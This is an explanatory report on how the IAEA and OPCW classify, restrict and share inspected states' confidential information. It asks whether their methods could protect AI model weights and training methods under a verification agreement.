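# How the IAEA and the OPCW protect inspected states' secrets, and whether their methods could protect AI model weights and training methods

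## Why inspection puts an inspected state's secrets at risk

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, are international organisations that send inspectors into states to check that they keep their treaty promises about nuclear and chemical weapons. Each has a permanent staff, the Secretariat, which includes the inspectors and works under a Director General. They visit some military sites and many civilian ones, such as power reactors, fuel plants and ordinary chemical works. The owners of both kinds of site have information they want to keep secret, and the two organisations have spent decades working out how to inspect a site without revealing it. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that some scholars, and public figures such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have turned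 to the IAEA as a possible model for international control of artificial intelligence.

### What the IAEA checks

The IAEA uses a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, called "safeguards", to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It applies safeguards under agreements with each state. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must declare all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA must apply safeguards to that material. According to the IAEA, 182 states had such an agreement in force in 2024.

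Eight states have looser agreements, described on the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* page. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which the state offers facilities and the IAEA selects from among them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have item-specific agreements, which cover only the material, facilities and other items they list. All eight can therefore keep their most sensitive sites out of the system. The IAEA's experience with secrets comes mostly from states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons.

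A state first declares its relevant sites, materials and activities, and inspectors then check the declaration. According to the IAEA, its inspectors audit a facility's accounting and operating records against the state's reports, verify the stock of nuclear material and any changes to it, and take environmental samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, cameras record the material and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Routine inspections are limited to "strategic points", the places in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. But the state must also give the IAEA design information about any new facility as soon as it decides to build it, and inspectors can keep checking that information until the facility is decommissioned.

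The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that 137 of the 182 states also had in force in 2024, goes much further. It gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site, in some cases at two hours' notice, and requires the state to report on its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of sensitive nuclear equipment. The protocol adds these requirements because inspectors cannot learn about an undeclared plant from the accounts for declared material, even when those accounts are perfect.

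IAEA safeguards are a large operation. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which did not require permission to enter any site.

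### What the OPCW checks

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), its Secretariat verifies the destruction of declared stockpiles, inspects military and industrial sites, and monitors trade in the chemicals the Convention lists.

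Those lists are the three schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve and blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses, and is the most tightly controlled. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that could be used in a weapons programme but also have some legitimate uses, generally on a modest scale. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry often makes in bulk. The discrete organic chemicals are a huge class outside the schedules that includes nearly every carbon compound. A site that makes more than 200 tonnes of them a year is open to verification, and the threshold drops to 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

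The Convention, as quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), requires every member state to make annual declarations about the relevant chemicals and facilities. For scheduled chemicals, a state reports what its sites did last year and what it expects them to do next year.

Most OPCW inspections in the United Kingdom have been at sites that were not built for weapons, and some of those sites belong to firms with competitors. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the OPCW has carried out 227 inspections in the country since 1997, and 149 of them concerned Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or discrete organic chemicals. The national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. OPCW inspectors came five times in 2025. Two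 visits were to the defence laboratory at Porton Down, one to its small Schedule 1 facility and one to the place where it stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The other three were to producers of discrete organic chemicals, and at one of these the inspectors took and analysed samples to check whether the activity on site matched the declaration.

### Proof by disclosure

A state proves that it complies with a treaty by disclosing information, which can be useful to people other than the inspector. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that, while the Convention was being negotiated, chemical companies feared losing business secrets and governments feared for their security. It also describes a widely shared view that the Convention could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control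 treaty, partly because chemicals are harder to detect than nuclear material. IAEA safeguards follow uranium, plutonium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to find. The Convention covers a very large number of chemicals, and detecting them takes a wide range of sophisticated equipment, so inspectors have to use more instruments and take more samples inside factories.

An OPCW inspection team may come across information on site that a competitor could use. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), which sets detailed rules for protecting what inspectors and the Secretariat learn, lists examples including process flow diagrams, plans and photographs of the plant, the parameters of a technological process, and a list of customers with the quantities each one bought. Even the forward-looking declaration, which contains no recipe, reveals roughly how much a plant is due to make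 next year. When deciding whether information is confidential, the Director-General must consider the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a firm, a person or the Convention itself, and the "particular or selective advantage" it could give to somebody else. The Director-General must balance these against the needs of effective verification and the benefits of spreading general information about how states and the OPCW carry out the Convention.

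A rival state may want to know how advanced a neighbour's industry or chemical defences are, but an attacker needs only to know where the facilities are. In June 2025, military attacks struck declared nuclear facilities in Iran. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had not had access to any of the affected facilities since the attacks. Even a government that does not believe inspection data guided those strikes can see that its own declaration lists locations an attacker could use.

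The Convention places obligations on both sides. The OPCW must inspect "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still achieves the inspection's purpose, and may ask only for the information it needs. The inspected state must still demonstrate compliance, and may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. The OPCW states in its policy that disclosure and secrecy are "not necessarily in conflict". This seems right for much of what inspectors handle. An inspector checking that a factory used forty tonnes of a chemical as declared needs to see the forty tonnes accounted for, and can do that without learning what makes the product sell. The claim becomes weaker the more closely a secret is tied to what the inspector must check, and it fails when the two are the same.

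Strict secrecy also has drawbacks. Greco, writing when the IAEA had already been running safeguards for decades, judged that the alleged cases of misconduct by its staff had been few and not very significant. He worried more that strict secrecy left the public knowing too little to have confidence in the treaties. States that rely on an inspectorate also gain little from it if it protects every secret and can't tell anyone what it found.

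### Three kinds of information

The OPCW's policy treats information on a site differently depending on how it relates to the Convention. An imaginary factory that turns a Schedule 2 chemical into a pesticide can illustrate this.

The first kind is information relevant to compliance: how much of the chemical came in, how much went into the product, and how much is in storage. The inspectors are there to collect this information, and the state has to provide it.

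The second kind is irrelevant to compliance, but the inspectors see it anyway. This can happen by accident, as when they walk past a display showing the temperature and pressure inside an unrelated reactor. The managers may also deliberately open the building next door to show that it contains no weapons equipment, which lets the inspectors see whatever else is inside. Inspectors are not allowed to record, in any form, or pass on sensitive information that they learn incidentally.

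The third kind is irrelevant to compliance, and the state withholds it. The recipe for the factory's catalyst might be an example. Inspectors have to respect the refusal if it is consistent with the state's rights and obligations under the Convention.

Somebody has to decide which kind a given fact belongs to, and according to the policy, the answer depends heavily on circumstances. The factory's customer list has no bearing on compliance until the accounts come up five tonnes short, when it may become the most relevant document there. Withheld information is harder to judge, because inspectors must accept that it is irrelevant without having seen it, and states will want to withhold information whether they are hiding a violation or protecting a valuable secret. Inspections therefore use managed access, the arrangements by which an inspected state limits what inspectors see while still letting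 them check compliance.

### How secrets get out

Once a state no longer has sole control of information, the information can leak in several ways, and a rule that blocks one may do nothing to stop the others.

The most obvious way for secrets to leak is through the inspectors themselves. The OPCW's policy states that people can acquire information through any of the senses and merely by being present, and that even their clothes and belongings can become sources of it. Dust on a boot, for example, can serve as a chemical sample. Inspectors also remember what they saw, which no exit search can prevent, and will some day work for someone else. States have pressed for guarantees against such leaks, especially after allegations in the 1990s that intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying.

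The OPCW's Secretariat also keeps declarations, inspection reports, samples and their analyses, and agreements on how to inspect particular facilities, from many states. A thief or disloyal employee with access to this material could expose dozens of countries at once, whereas an inspector who talks reveals only what one person saw. The OPCW therefore ranks confidential information by sensitivity and restricts who may have it.

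The treaties also expose an inspected state's secrets to other member states. The Convention requires the OPCW to pass certain information to all members, and the state that supplied it cannot stop this. The recipients must keep confidential information confidential, but each does so under its own legal system, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy accepts that practice "will naturally differ". A shared secret is therefore about as safe as the least careful government keeps it. In a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another, the requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The observer may then see some confidential information on behalf of the accusing government. The IAEA also passes information to member states, since it reports to a Board of Governors made up of them. The 1960s safeguards rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026)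 already allowed staff to give the Board specific information about a state, but only as far as safeguards required.

The last route is publication, some of which is lawful. Each year the IAEA publishes its conclusions, which reveal very little. For 2024 it found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. Reports on contested cases are more detailed. On 10 June 2026 the Board lifted the restriction on a report on Iran by the IAEA (2026), making public a document written for governments. Other reports become public without the Board's approval. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA issued a confidential report on Iran, and CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described it the same day, because Reuters had seen a copy. Readers learned that Iran had not let inspectors into an enrichment plant or shown them its design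 plans. The plans themselves stayed secret only because Iran had never given them to the IAEA.

### The same conflict over AI

An agreement limiting AI development would create the same problem for model weights and training methods. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Training methods are the algorithms, data choices and settings used to produce it, and many of them can be described in a few sentences. Wasil discusses proposals to confine the most advanced research to a joint international project and prohibit it everywhere else, and points out that this would require some way of detecting unauthorised projects. A state would then have to show what its data centres were and were not computing. The most convincing way to do so would be to open the training code, the data and the finished model to inspectors, but this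 would also expose the state's secrets most completely. The pesticide factory's catalyst has nothing to do with nerve gas, so the state can try to keep it out of the inspection. But if an agreement restricted how developers may train their models, inspectors might have to verify the training method itself. The method would then belong to the first kind of information, which a state has to provide, and an inspector who understood it could take it home without copying any files.

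## How the OPCW classifies and handles confidential information

Two texts govern confidential information at the OPCW. The first, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Section A sets general principles for handling information, and section B sets rules for the Secretariat's staff. The second, the Policy on Confidentiality, expands these few pages into detailed procedures. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, adopted the policy in 1997 and amended it in 2005 and 2017.

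The Director-General has primary responsibility for the system and, under the policy, remains personally responsible for what any delegate does. An Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises the daily work, and a separate office audits it.

### Two tests for confidentiality

The OPCW treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. The OPCW does not have to agree. Information is also confidential if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the mechanisms for carrying out the Convention.

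The second test covers papers that a state forgot to mark and papers that no state wrote. For example, the Director-General can protect a list of the plants that inspectors intend to visit next month. The list is not any state's secret, but disclosing it would damage the inspections by giving plant operators extra time to prepare.

Under the OPCW's policy, even incorrect information counts, so a declaration with a mistake in it gets the same protection as an accurate one.

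### Three levels

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, mainly by how much damage disclosure could do.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a firm, a government body or a person | General reports on the results of verification; routine confidential letters between states and the Secretariat; less sensitive internal working papers |
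| Protected | May cause "substantial damage" to the same interests | Unpublished technical information about production processes; general information about sales and costs; inspection plans and reports; agreements on how to inspect a particular plant |
| Highly Protected | Would cause "serious damage" to them, including damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analyses; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; detailed customer lists |

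The full labels are "OPCW Restricted" and so on. The prefix stops anybody from confusing them with the labels of a national secrecy system.

The criteria are vague, and probably have to be. Nobody can say exactly where substantial damage ends and serious damage begins, so an official choosing a level will probably rely on the examples. But annual declarations appear among the examples for all three levels, because the policy lets the declaring state choose. A government that considers its chemical industry unremarkable may mark its declaration Restricted while a neighbour marks a very similar one Highly Protected, and the Secretariat has to respect both labels.

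When there is doubt, the rules default to the highest classification, Highly Protected. If a plant manager shows an inspector something sensitive without naming a level, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected until the inspected state specifies otherwise. Inspectors may not record sensitive information that is unrelated to compliance, but if some of it reaches The Hague by mistake, or by agreement with the state, it also becomes Highly Protected unless the state chooses another level.

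Documents at higher levels take more work to handle. At every level, staff must mark the document and record each colleague who has had access to it, with the date and time. Staff may open a Protected or Highly Protected document only if their professional duties explicitly require it. For Highly Protected documents, the Secretariat must also put the scope of each person's access in writing, case by case. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the registered consent of an authorised senior colleague. Staff then number the copies, record who received each one, and file or destroy any that are left over.

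A document takes the classification level of its most sensitive content, so one paragraph could make a long report hard to use. Authors can avoid this by marking each paragraph separately or moving the confidential material into an annex.

### Who sets the level and who can lower it

A state sets the classification level of the information it supplies. If it sends something that looks confidential but has no label, the Director-General applies a provisional level and must promptly ask the state to confirm, change or remove it. Secretariat staff give a provisional level to each document they write, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

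However, many of the documents that staff write draw on information from states. An analyst who summarises several declarations must give the summary at least the highest classification level among them. The summary may need a higher level, because facts can reveal more together than separately. For example, ten declarations might each give the output of a single plant, while the summary shows that a whole region depends on one of those plants.

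A state can change the classification level of its own information at any time. The Director-General may first discuss the consequences with the state, but must then carry out the request. Anybody else needs the state's written consent to change the level. Other states that have received the document may request a change, as may Secretariat staff who are at least branch heads and use the document in their work, but both must show a clear operational need. The consent rule also applies when other documents repeat the information. If a Secretariat report repeats a figure from a British declaration, the Secretariat cannot lower the figure's classification without the British government's written consent.

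A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. This default fits badly with the OPCW's Annex, which calls for clear criteria to ensure the "justified durability" of confidentiality. Under the policy, the Director-General may periodically review old records and ask states to agree to declassify them, partly to reduce the size of the archive. But a government gains very little by agreeing, and takes a small risk. The production figures of a plant that closed twenty years ago may stay secret only because no official has a reason to reply to the request. Automatic expiry would also be a problem, because the OPCW would have to guess when a process stops being worth copying, and a chemical firm may use the same process for decades.

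### Who may read it

A document's classification level determines how strictly it must be protected, not who receives it. All member states are entitled to receive a declaration marked Highly Protected, while a Restricted memo about the Secretariat's internal business may have only two authorised readers. Otherwise, any state could hide its declaration from its neighbours by choosing the highest level.

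Staff inside the Secretariat receive confidential information on a need-to-know basis. A specific duty must require it, whatever the person's rank, so a director whose work does not involve a certain plant has no right to see its file. The Director-General decides disputed cases.

The OPCW applies the need-to-know rule mainly through job descriptions. Under the Annex, each post in the Secretariat must have a formal description of the confidential information its holder needs, if any. The Secretariat also keeps a register of the staff who regularly use confidential information about each state. It must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee for access to confidential information about activities there. For inspectors, notice of their proposed designation meets this requirement. States can influence the choice of inspectors. According to the UK National Authority's guide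 for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the government has accepted each inspector who takes part in an inspection in the country. For other staff, the Annex requires notice but does not mention a right to object.

States sought stronger protections than the OPCW's in another negotiation. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, compared the Annex with a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft copied most of the OPCW's rules, but it also let a state refuse an employee's clearance in writing within the 30 days and required the organisation to keep access records for ten years. The OPCW's policy requires staff to keep such records but does not specify how long. States never adopted the protocol.

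Staff must log on to the OPCW's computers as themselves, so the access records show who opened each file. Auditors regularly check these records. Access records can't stop an authorised reader from talking about a file. They are most useful after a leak, when they give an investigator a short list of people who could have talked.

The Secretariat also stores information about inspected plants under codes, so that someone who finds a stray page can't immediately tell which plant it describes. The Annex requires this only as far as effective verification allows. The contents of a page may still identify the plant. For example, if only one factory in Europe makes a certain chemical, anybody in the trade could identify the factory from a page that names the chemical.

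### What staff promise

Under the Annex, the Director-General, inspectors and other staff may never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. The Annex also forbids staff to give anyone outside the Secretariat any information they have through their work on a member state, whether or not it is confidential.

Each staff member also signs an individual secrecy agreement, which covers the period of employment and the five years after it. An inspector who retired at the end of 2019 has therefore had no secrecy agreement in force since the end of 2024, but still has a duty of silence under the Annex. That duty is probably much harder to enforce against the inspector than a signed personal promise, because a treaty mainly creates obligations for states. The secrecy agreements in the biological weapons draft that Pearson and Sims examined had no end date.

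Whether five years is enough depends on the secret. A customer list would probably be out of date by then, but a good production process could still be worth stealing, and a retired chemist could still remember how it worked.

The OPCW also trains staff in confidentiality, reminds them of the penalties for breaches, and considers each employee's record of protecting information when it evaluates performance. Outsiders who need confidential information for the OPCW's work, such as laboratories that analyse samples, must have specific authorisation from the Director-General or one senior delegate and must accept their own secrecy agreement.

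### Release to outsiders

The OPCW uses "release" to mean disclosure to anyone outside the organisation and its member governments, such as a journalist, another international body or a state that has not joined the Convention. The Director-General can publish general information that does not concern any particular state, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state that has requested or agreed to its publication. Requests to release anything else go to the Conference or to the Executive Council, a governing body made up of member states.

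A declassified document still needs approval under separate rules before it can be made public. The OPCW (2008) told national authorities that it strictly controlled even unclassified information from member states and needed a state's consent to publish any of it.

The OPCW can also release information to a limited audience, and may have to when the Council or the Conference brings a serious matter to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly, or asks the International Court of Justice for an opinion. The Director-General must confirm that the recipient can protect any classified information, and should put that information into a less sensitive form where possible. The Director-General may also propose conditions, such as having the recipient return the document after a certain time or view it only on a screen during a meeting.

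The OPCW can release confidential information without further consultation if the state concerned agrees. Otherwise the Council or the Conference has to decide whether to release it, and the Director-General is still supposed to obtain the state's written consent. A state must not withhold consent to avoid its obligations under the Convention. But the release rules include no procedure for deciding whether a state is refusing for that reason, and the state most likely to refuse is one that other members want to report to the Security Council.

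### The papers of one inspection

To see how these rules work together, suppose the imaginary factory that turns a Schedule 2 chemical into a pesticide is in England, and the OPCW decides to inspect it.

The first paper is the declaration. The firm tells the UK National Authority how much of the chemical it used last year, and British officials include this in the national declaration, which they mark Protected. Under the OPCW's 2008 instructions, an accredited representative would deliver the declaration by appointment to a particular room in The Hague, where two staff members would check the representative's identity card and sign a receipt. The OPCW asked states not to send classified papers by email, post, courier or fax, because it could not guarantee that nobody had read them on the way. The current policy also allows secure electronic transmission. When the declaration arrives, staff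 register it and store the factory's details under a code. Other member states can receive copies.

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the factory, and they can stay for up to 96 hours. The inspection begins with a briefing from the firm. According to the UK National Authority, inspectors know little or nothing about the manufacturing process before they arrive, because states do not declare it to the OPCW. The firm's most valuable secrets therefore stay on site at least until the inspectors arrive.

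The process flow diagram shows how the factory's equipment fits together, and the inspectors may need it to understand what they see. In most inspections, the policy allows such a diagram to stay at the plant, and the Annex allows the plant to keep it locked up. The details depend on the facility agreement, which the OPCW and the inspected state negotiate for a particular plant. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) leaves blanks for the classification of the plant's documents, the use of a "dual control container" to store them on site, and the procedure for giving the state copies of the inspectors' notebooks.

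The U.S. government's *Facility Agreements*, a draft for Schedule 2 plants, shows how a government might fill in some of these blanks. Under the draft, officials mark and number every document they give to the inspectors and put it into one of three groups. Inspectors may take some documents away, use others only on site, and read the rest only while someone from the government or the plant supervises them. They return a supervised document as soon as they finish with it. If they expect a later team to need the document, they can ask to have it kept at the plant in a container sealed by both sides.

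If the English factory has a similar agreement, an inspector can compare the diagram with the actual pipes and tanks while a manager watches, and then hand it back. The inspectors must protect the diagram as if it were Highly Protected during the visit, but the Secretariat never has to classify, copy or store it, so a thief who broke into the files in The Hague would not find it there. This protects the diagram better than any label can. However, an analyst in The Hague who later doubts the inspectors' conclusion can't look at the diagram again without sending somebody back to the factory.

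The inspectors may also want a sample, although the OPCW takes samples only occasionally at industrial sites. The factory's staff draw the sample while the inspectors and British officials watch, and the inspectors analyse it on site if they can. Under the U.S. government's draft, the inspectors can ask for the sample to be split into at least four parts. They analyse one at the plant and may keep another in reserve, and the state and the plant may keep one each. The inspectors must destroy their reserve part within 60 days.

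A sample is harder to control than a diagram, because nobody can black out part of it. The reaction mixture might contain traces of the factory's secret catalyst, which a chemist looking for nerve agents could also find. The policy therefore classes samples and their analyses as Highly Protected by default. If a sample goes to an outside laboratory, the laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement. It later destroys what is left or returns it to the Secretariat, and there is a procedure for informing the inspected state.

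The inspection report is the main document that leaves the factory. The inspectors write their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing their other work and show a draft to the firm and to British officials, who can point out mistakes and suggest changes to protect business information. But under the OPCW's policy, a state may not object to information in the preliminary findings if the inspectors, after full consultation, still maintain that it is relevant to compliance.

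The UK National Authority's guide includes the OPCW's template for such findings at producers of discrete organic chemicals. The template has a table listing the records that the inspectors reviewed, and one column shows whether each document went into the sealed container or left the site. A report on the pesticide factory could therefore list the process diagram as reviewed without reproducing it.

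The firm has to agree to the report's classification, and the UK National Authority recommends the same level as the declaration, which in this case is Protected. British officials check that the departing inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any document without the factory's full consent. The OPCW usually issues the final report within two weeks. In The Hague, only staff who need the report for their work may read it, and it stays Protected until the British government agrees to a change.

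### Copies in other capitals

The declaration reveals the least about how the factory works, but the OPCW shares it the most widely. The Annex obliges the OPCW to give every member state the others' declarations, along with general reports on the results of verification. A state that has given up chemical weapons wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and might not accept the Secretariat's word for it. The policy therefore treats every member state as having an "unconditional" need to know this information.

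The OPCW's controls end when another government receives its copy of a declaration. That government must protect the declaration at least as well as it protects its own information of comparable classification. In the UK, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime, with a few defined exceptions. The OPCW's confidentiality policy requires other states to take the legal and administrative measures that "they judge to be necessary", and these may be much weaker than the UK's.

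The OPCW can ask a government how it handles confidential information it has received, and the government must answer. The answer can include the names of the people who have received the information, and the Director-General may ask all members for regular reports. But under the policy, a government is expected "at least" to confirm that its standards are adequate, and the OPCW has no right to inspect the ministry. OPCW staff in The Hague number, log and audit confidential documents, but when a document is held in a foreign ministry, the only evidence that it is well protected may be a letter from that ministry.

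The drafters knew about this gap. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality, Eighth Report* (1995), which contained the draft policy, stated that the draft prescribed no internal measures for member states. The group was supposed to discuss how national courts might deal with people who broke confidentiality, and whether victims should be compensated. It made some progress on cases involving the Secretariat's own staff, but it had no new proposals to consider on compensation or the broader use of national courts, and it recommended more study. It also noted the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions" for serious breaches. The policy's 2017 revision still leaves national measures to the states, and adds only that they might develop such measures in separate agreements.

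The OPCW can't control how other governments handle the information it sends them, so it has to limit what it sends. A Schedule 2 declaration can show how much of a chemical a factory used without explaining how the factory used it. This works well for the pesticide firm, whose main secret is its catalyst. It would not help a firm whose main secret was how much it produced, because the declaration has to include that figure.

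## How the IAEA handles safeguards-confidential information

The IAEA shares far less of what states declare than the OPCW, whose members all receive one another's declarations. When a state reports its stocks of uranium and plutonium, the IAEA Secretariat keeps the report from other governments, except for what the Board of Governors needs to know. Within the Secretariat, only staff who need the information receive it. Such material is usually called safeguards-confidential information.

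The IAEA's rules for handling safeguards-confidential information have built up since 1956. The older, more general rules are in public treaties and model agreements, and the most detailed are in two papers that the Board endorsed in 1997. The IAEA has not published these papers, so outsiders know their contents only from quotations and summaries.

### A duty on each member of staff

The NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, approved in 1956. Article VII.F forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. "Staff" includes guards, so a guard who sees an inspector's file has the same duty as the inspector. The prohibition is subject to the staff's responsibilities to the Agency, so an inspector may tell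 a superior what a plant contains.

The article also forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Inspectors are citizens of member states, whose governments may be curious about the plants the inspectors visit.

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute does not define confidential information, sort it by sensitivity or set a penalty for disclosing it. Under Article VIII, the Agency must collect information from its members and encourage them to exchange knowledge about peaceful uses of atomic energy. The IAEA's founders expected it to spread nuclear knowledge as well as guard against its misuse, and the secrecy rule in Article VII was a short exception to the job of spreading knowledge.

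### Promises by the Agency

Safeguards agreements also bind the Agency as a whole to confidentiality. Most follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under the model, the Agency must "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. With a few exceptions, it also may not publish "any information" it obtains by applying the agreement, or give it to any state, organisation or person. This applies even to information that nobody has marked as secret. For example, an inspector who counts the fuel assemblies in a cooling pond may not tell a journalist the total, even if the operator considers the number harmless.

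The model agreement also limits what the Agency may collect. Like the OPCW, the Agency may require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities, including information about facilities.

A state may consider some design information too sensitive to let a copy leave the country. If the state asks, the Agency must be prepared to examine this information on the state's premises. The state does not have to send it to Vienna, as long as inspectors can readily examine it again. At a centrifuge enrichment plant, for example, the operator might send a plan showing where uranium enters and leaves, but let inspectors read the detailed drawings only at the plant.

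A centrifuge design could help a competitor, or a government that wanted to enrich uranium for a bomb. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, report that Germany made this point in 1996, when it called a late-1950s agreement, under which four Western states kept centrifuge technology classified, one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. If the IAEA leaked such a design, it would contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, which it is supposed to prevent.

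Examining drawings on the state's premises has much the same advantages and drawbacks as the OPCW's use of a sealed container at a chemical plant. If the state stops admitting inspectors, the Agency loses access to the drawings as well as the plant.

The right to keep information in the country belongs to the state, so a company has to persuade its government to protect a document. In the United States, the company must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) which document, or part of a document, it considers sensitive and give full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's concerns, including its competitive position, against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and can decide against the company before any inspector arrives.

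INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep military secrets from the Agency when it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the Agency how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of. But the Agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and procedure, and does not involve any "classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors cannot check the material again until it returns to safeguards.

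### More information and a stricter promise

Among other things, the Additional Protocol requires a state to describe every building on a nuclear site, provide a map of the site, and outline its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. States negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997 in a body called Committee 24, and many of them worried about giving the Agency so much information.

Some states negotiated a reduction in what the Secretariat requested. It wanted to know how much specialised equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, each location produced in a year and how much it could produce. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Brazil considered these figures sensitive, and Belgium warned that firms would be reluctant to reveal their actual production. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and output might be a sign of undeclared nuclear work. Germany thought rough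 estimates would be enough to notice such a gap. The final text requires a state to give only "a description of the scale of operations" at each location. Unlike a chemical firm under the OPCW's rules, a firm could therefore keep its exact output secret.

States took longer to agree on how to protect the information that remained. The Secretariat included no article on confidentiality in its first two drafts, and in the third it promised a "stringent regime" in a single sentence. In July 1996 Japan objected that this sentence provided no mechanism for protecting information, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality.

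Other states suggested ways to punish leaks. Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Brazil wanted the Agency and the injured state to use all available means against the person responsible, and noted that it would be hard to prosecute an inspector who revealed secrets after leaving the Agency. Spain wanted the protocol to specify the Agency's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret.

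The Secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail, but argued that practical measures should stay outside the protocol so that it could keep improving them. States largely accepted this. Article 15 commits the Agency to a stringent regime that includes principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for actual and alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The final text omits the German and Brazilian proposals on punishing leaks. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that the article leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide what happens after a breach and who acts.

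The Secretariat's argument was sensible, since computer-security rules from 1997 would be badly out of date by now, and the Board can revise a policy more easily than well over a hundred states can amend their protocols. But a government could read what protections the OPCW's Annex provided before ratifying the Convention, while Article 15 of the protocols only requires that rules exist.

States wanted the article's stricter rules mainly because they were about to give the Agency more information, not because of a scandal. Spain said during the talks that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which it had violated its older confidentiality duty, although Iran had been complaining about leaks since 2005.

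### The two Board papers of 1997

The Secretariat gave the Board its first paper on the new regime, GOV/2897, in February 1997. The Board generally endorsed it in March but asked for a supplement. Government experts discussed a draft that November, and the Board later adopted the resulting document, GOV/2959.

The most useful public source on their contents is a letter from Iran's ambassador in Vienna, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran wrote it to complain about how the Agency handled Iranian information, so it probably chose the passages that helped its case. But the letter was addressed to the Director General, whose staff had both papers and could easily have caught a misquotation.

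According to the letter, a state may ask the Agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the Agency may not declassify it without the state's consent. The papers acknowledge that spreading information about peaceful nuclear energy has always been one of the Agency's basic activities, but they call for "limited dissemination" in safeguards because states have a legitimate interest in protecting some information for safety or commercial reasons.

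The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by the Director General to the General Conference of all members, lists the main elements of the confidentiality regime: classification of information, need-to-know access, and several layers of security controls.

Public sources don't show whether the Secretariat can refuse a state's request to classify a document. Iran says it has often asked the Agency to treat everything it gathers in Iran as confidential, but the Agency has continued to put details into its reports. Either the Secretariat can decline such a request, or its right to inform the Board overrides the classification. The Agency also has not published its criteria for each classification level or the procedures that Article 15 requires for handling breaches.

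Governments have some oversight. The Secretariat sent the Board further papers on the confidentiality regime in 1998, 1999 and 2002, and the 1998 paper included notices reminding staff of their obligations. In 2020 the General Conference asked the Director General to keep reviewing and updating the procedures, and to report periodically to the Board on how they were working.

### Inside the Department of Safeguards

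The Department of Safeguards, the part of the Secretariat that employs the inspectors and analysts, sets and administers its own information-security rules because its information is so sensitive. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, the department has a general-purpose network with controls against targeted intrusions. It handles information at the higher classification levels in an environment with the same controls but no internet connection. It has also introduced a staff chatbot that runs on an offline language model on the Agency's premises, so staff don't have to send confidential text to an outside company.

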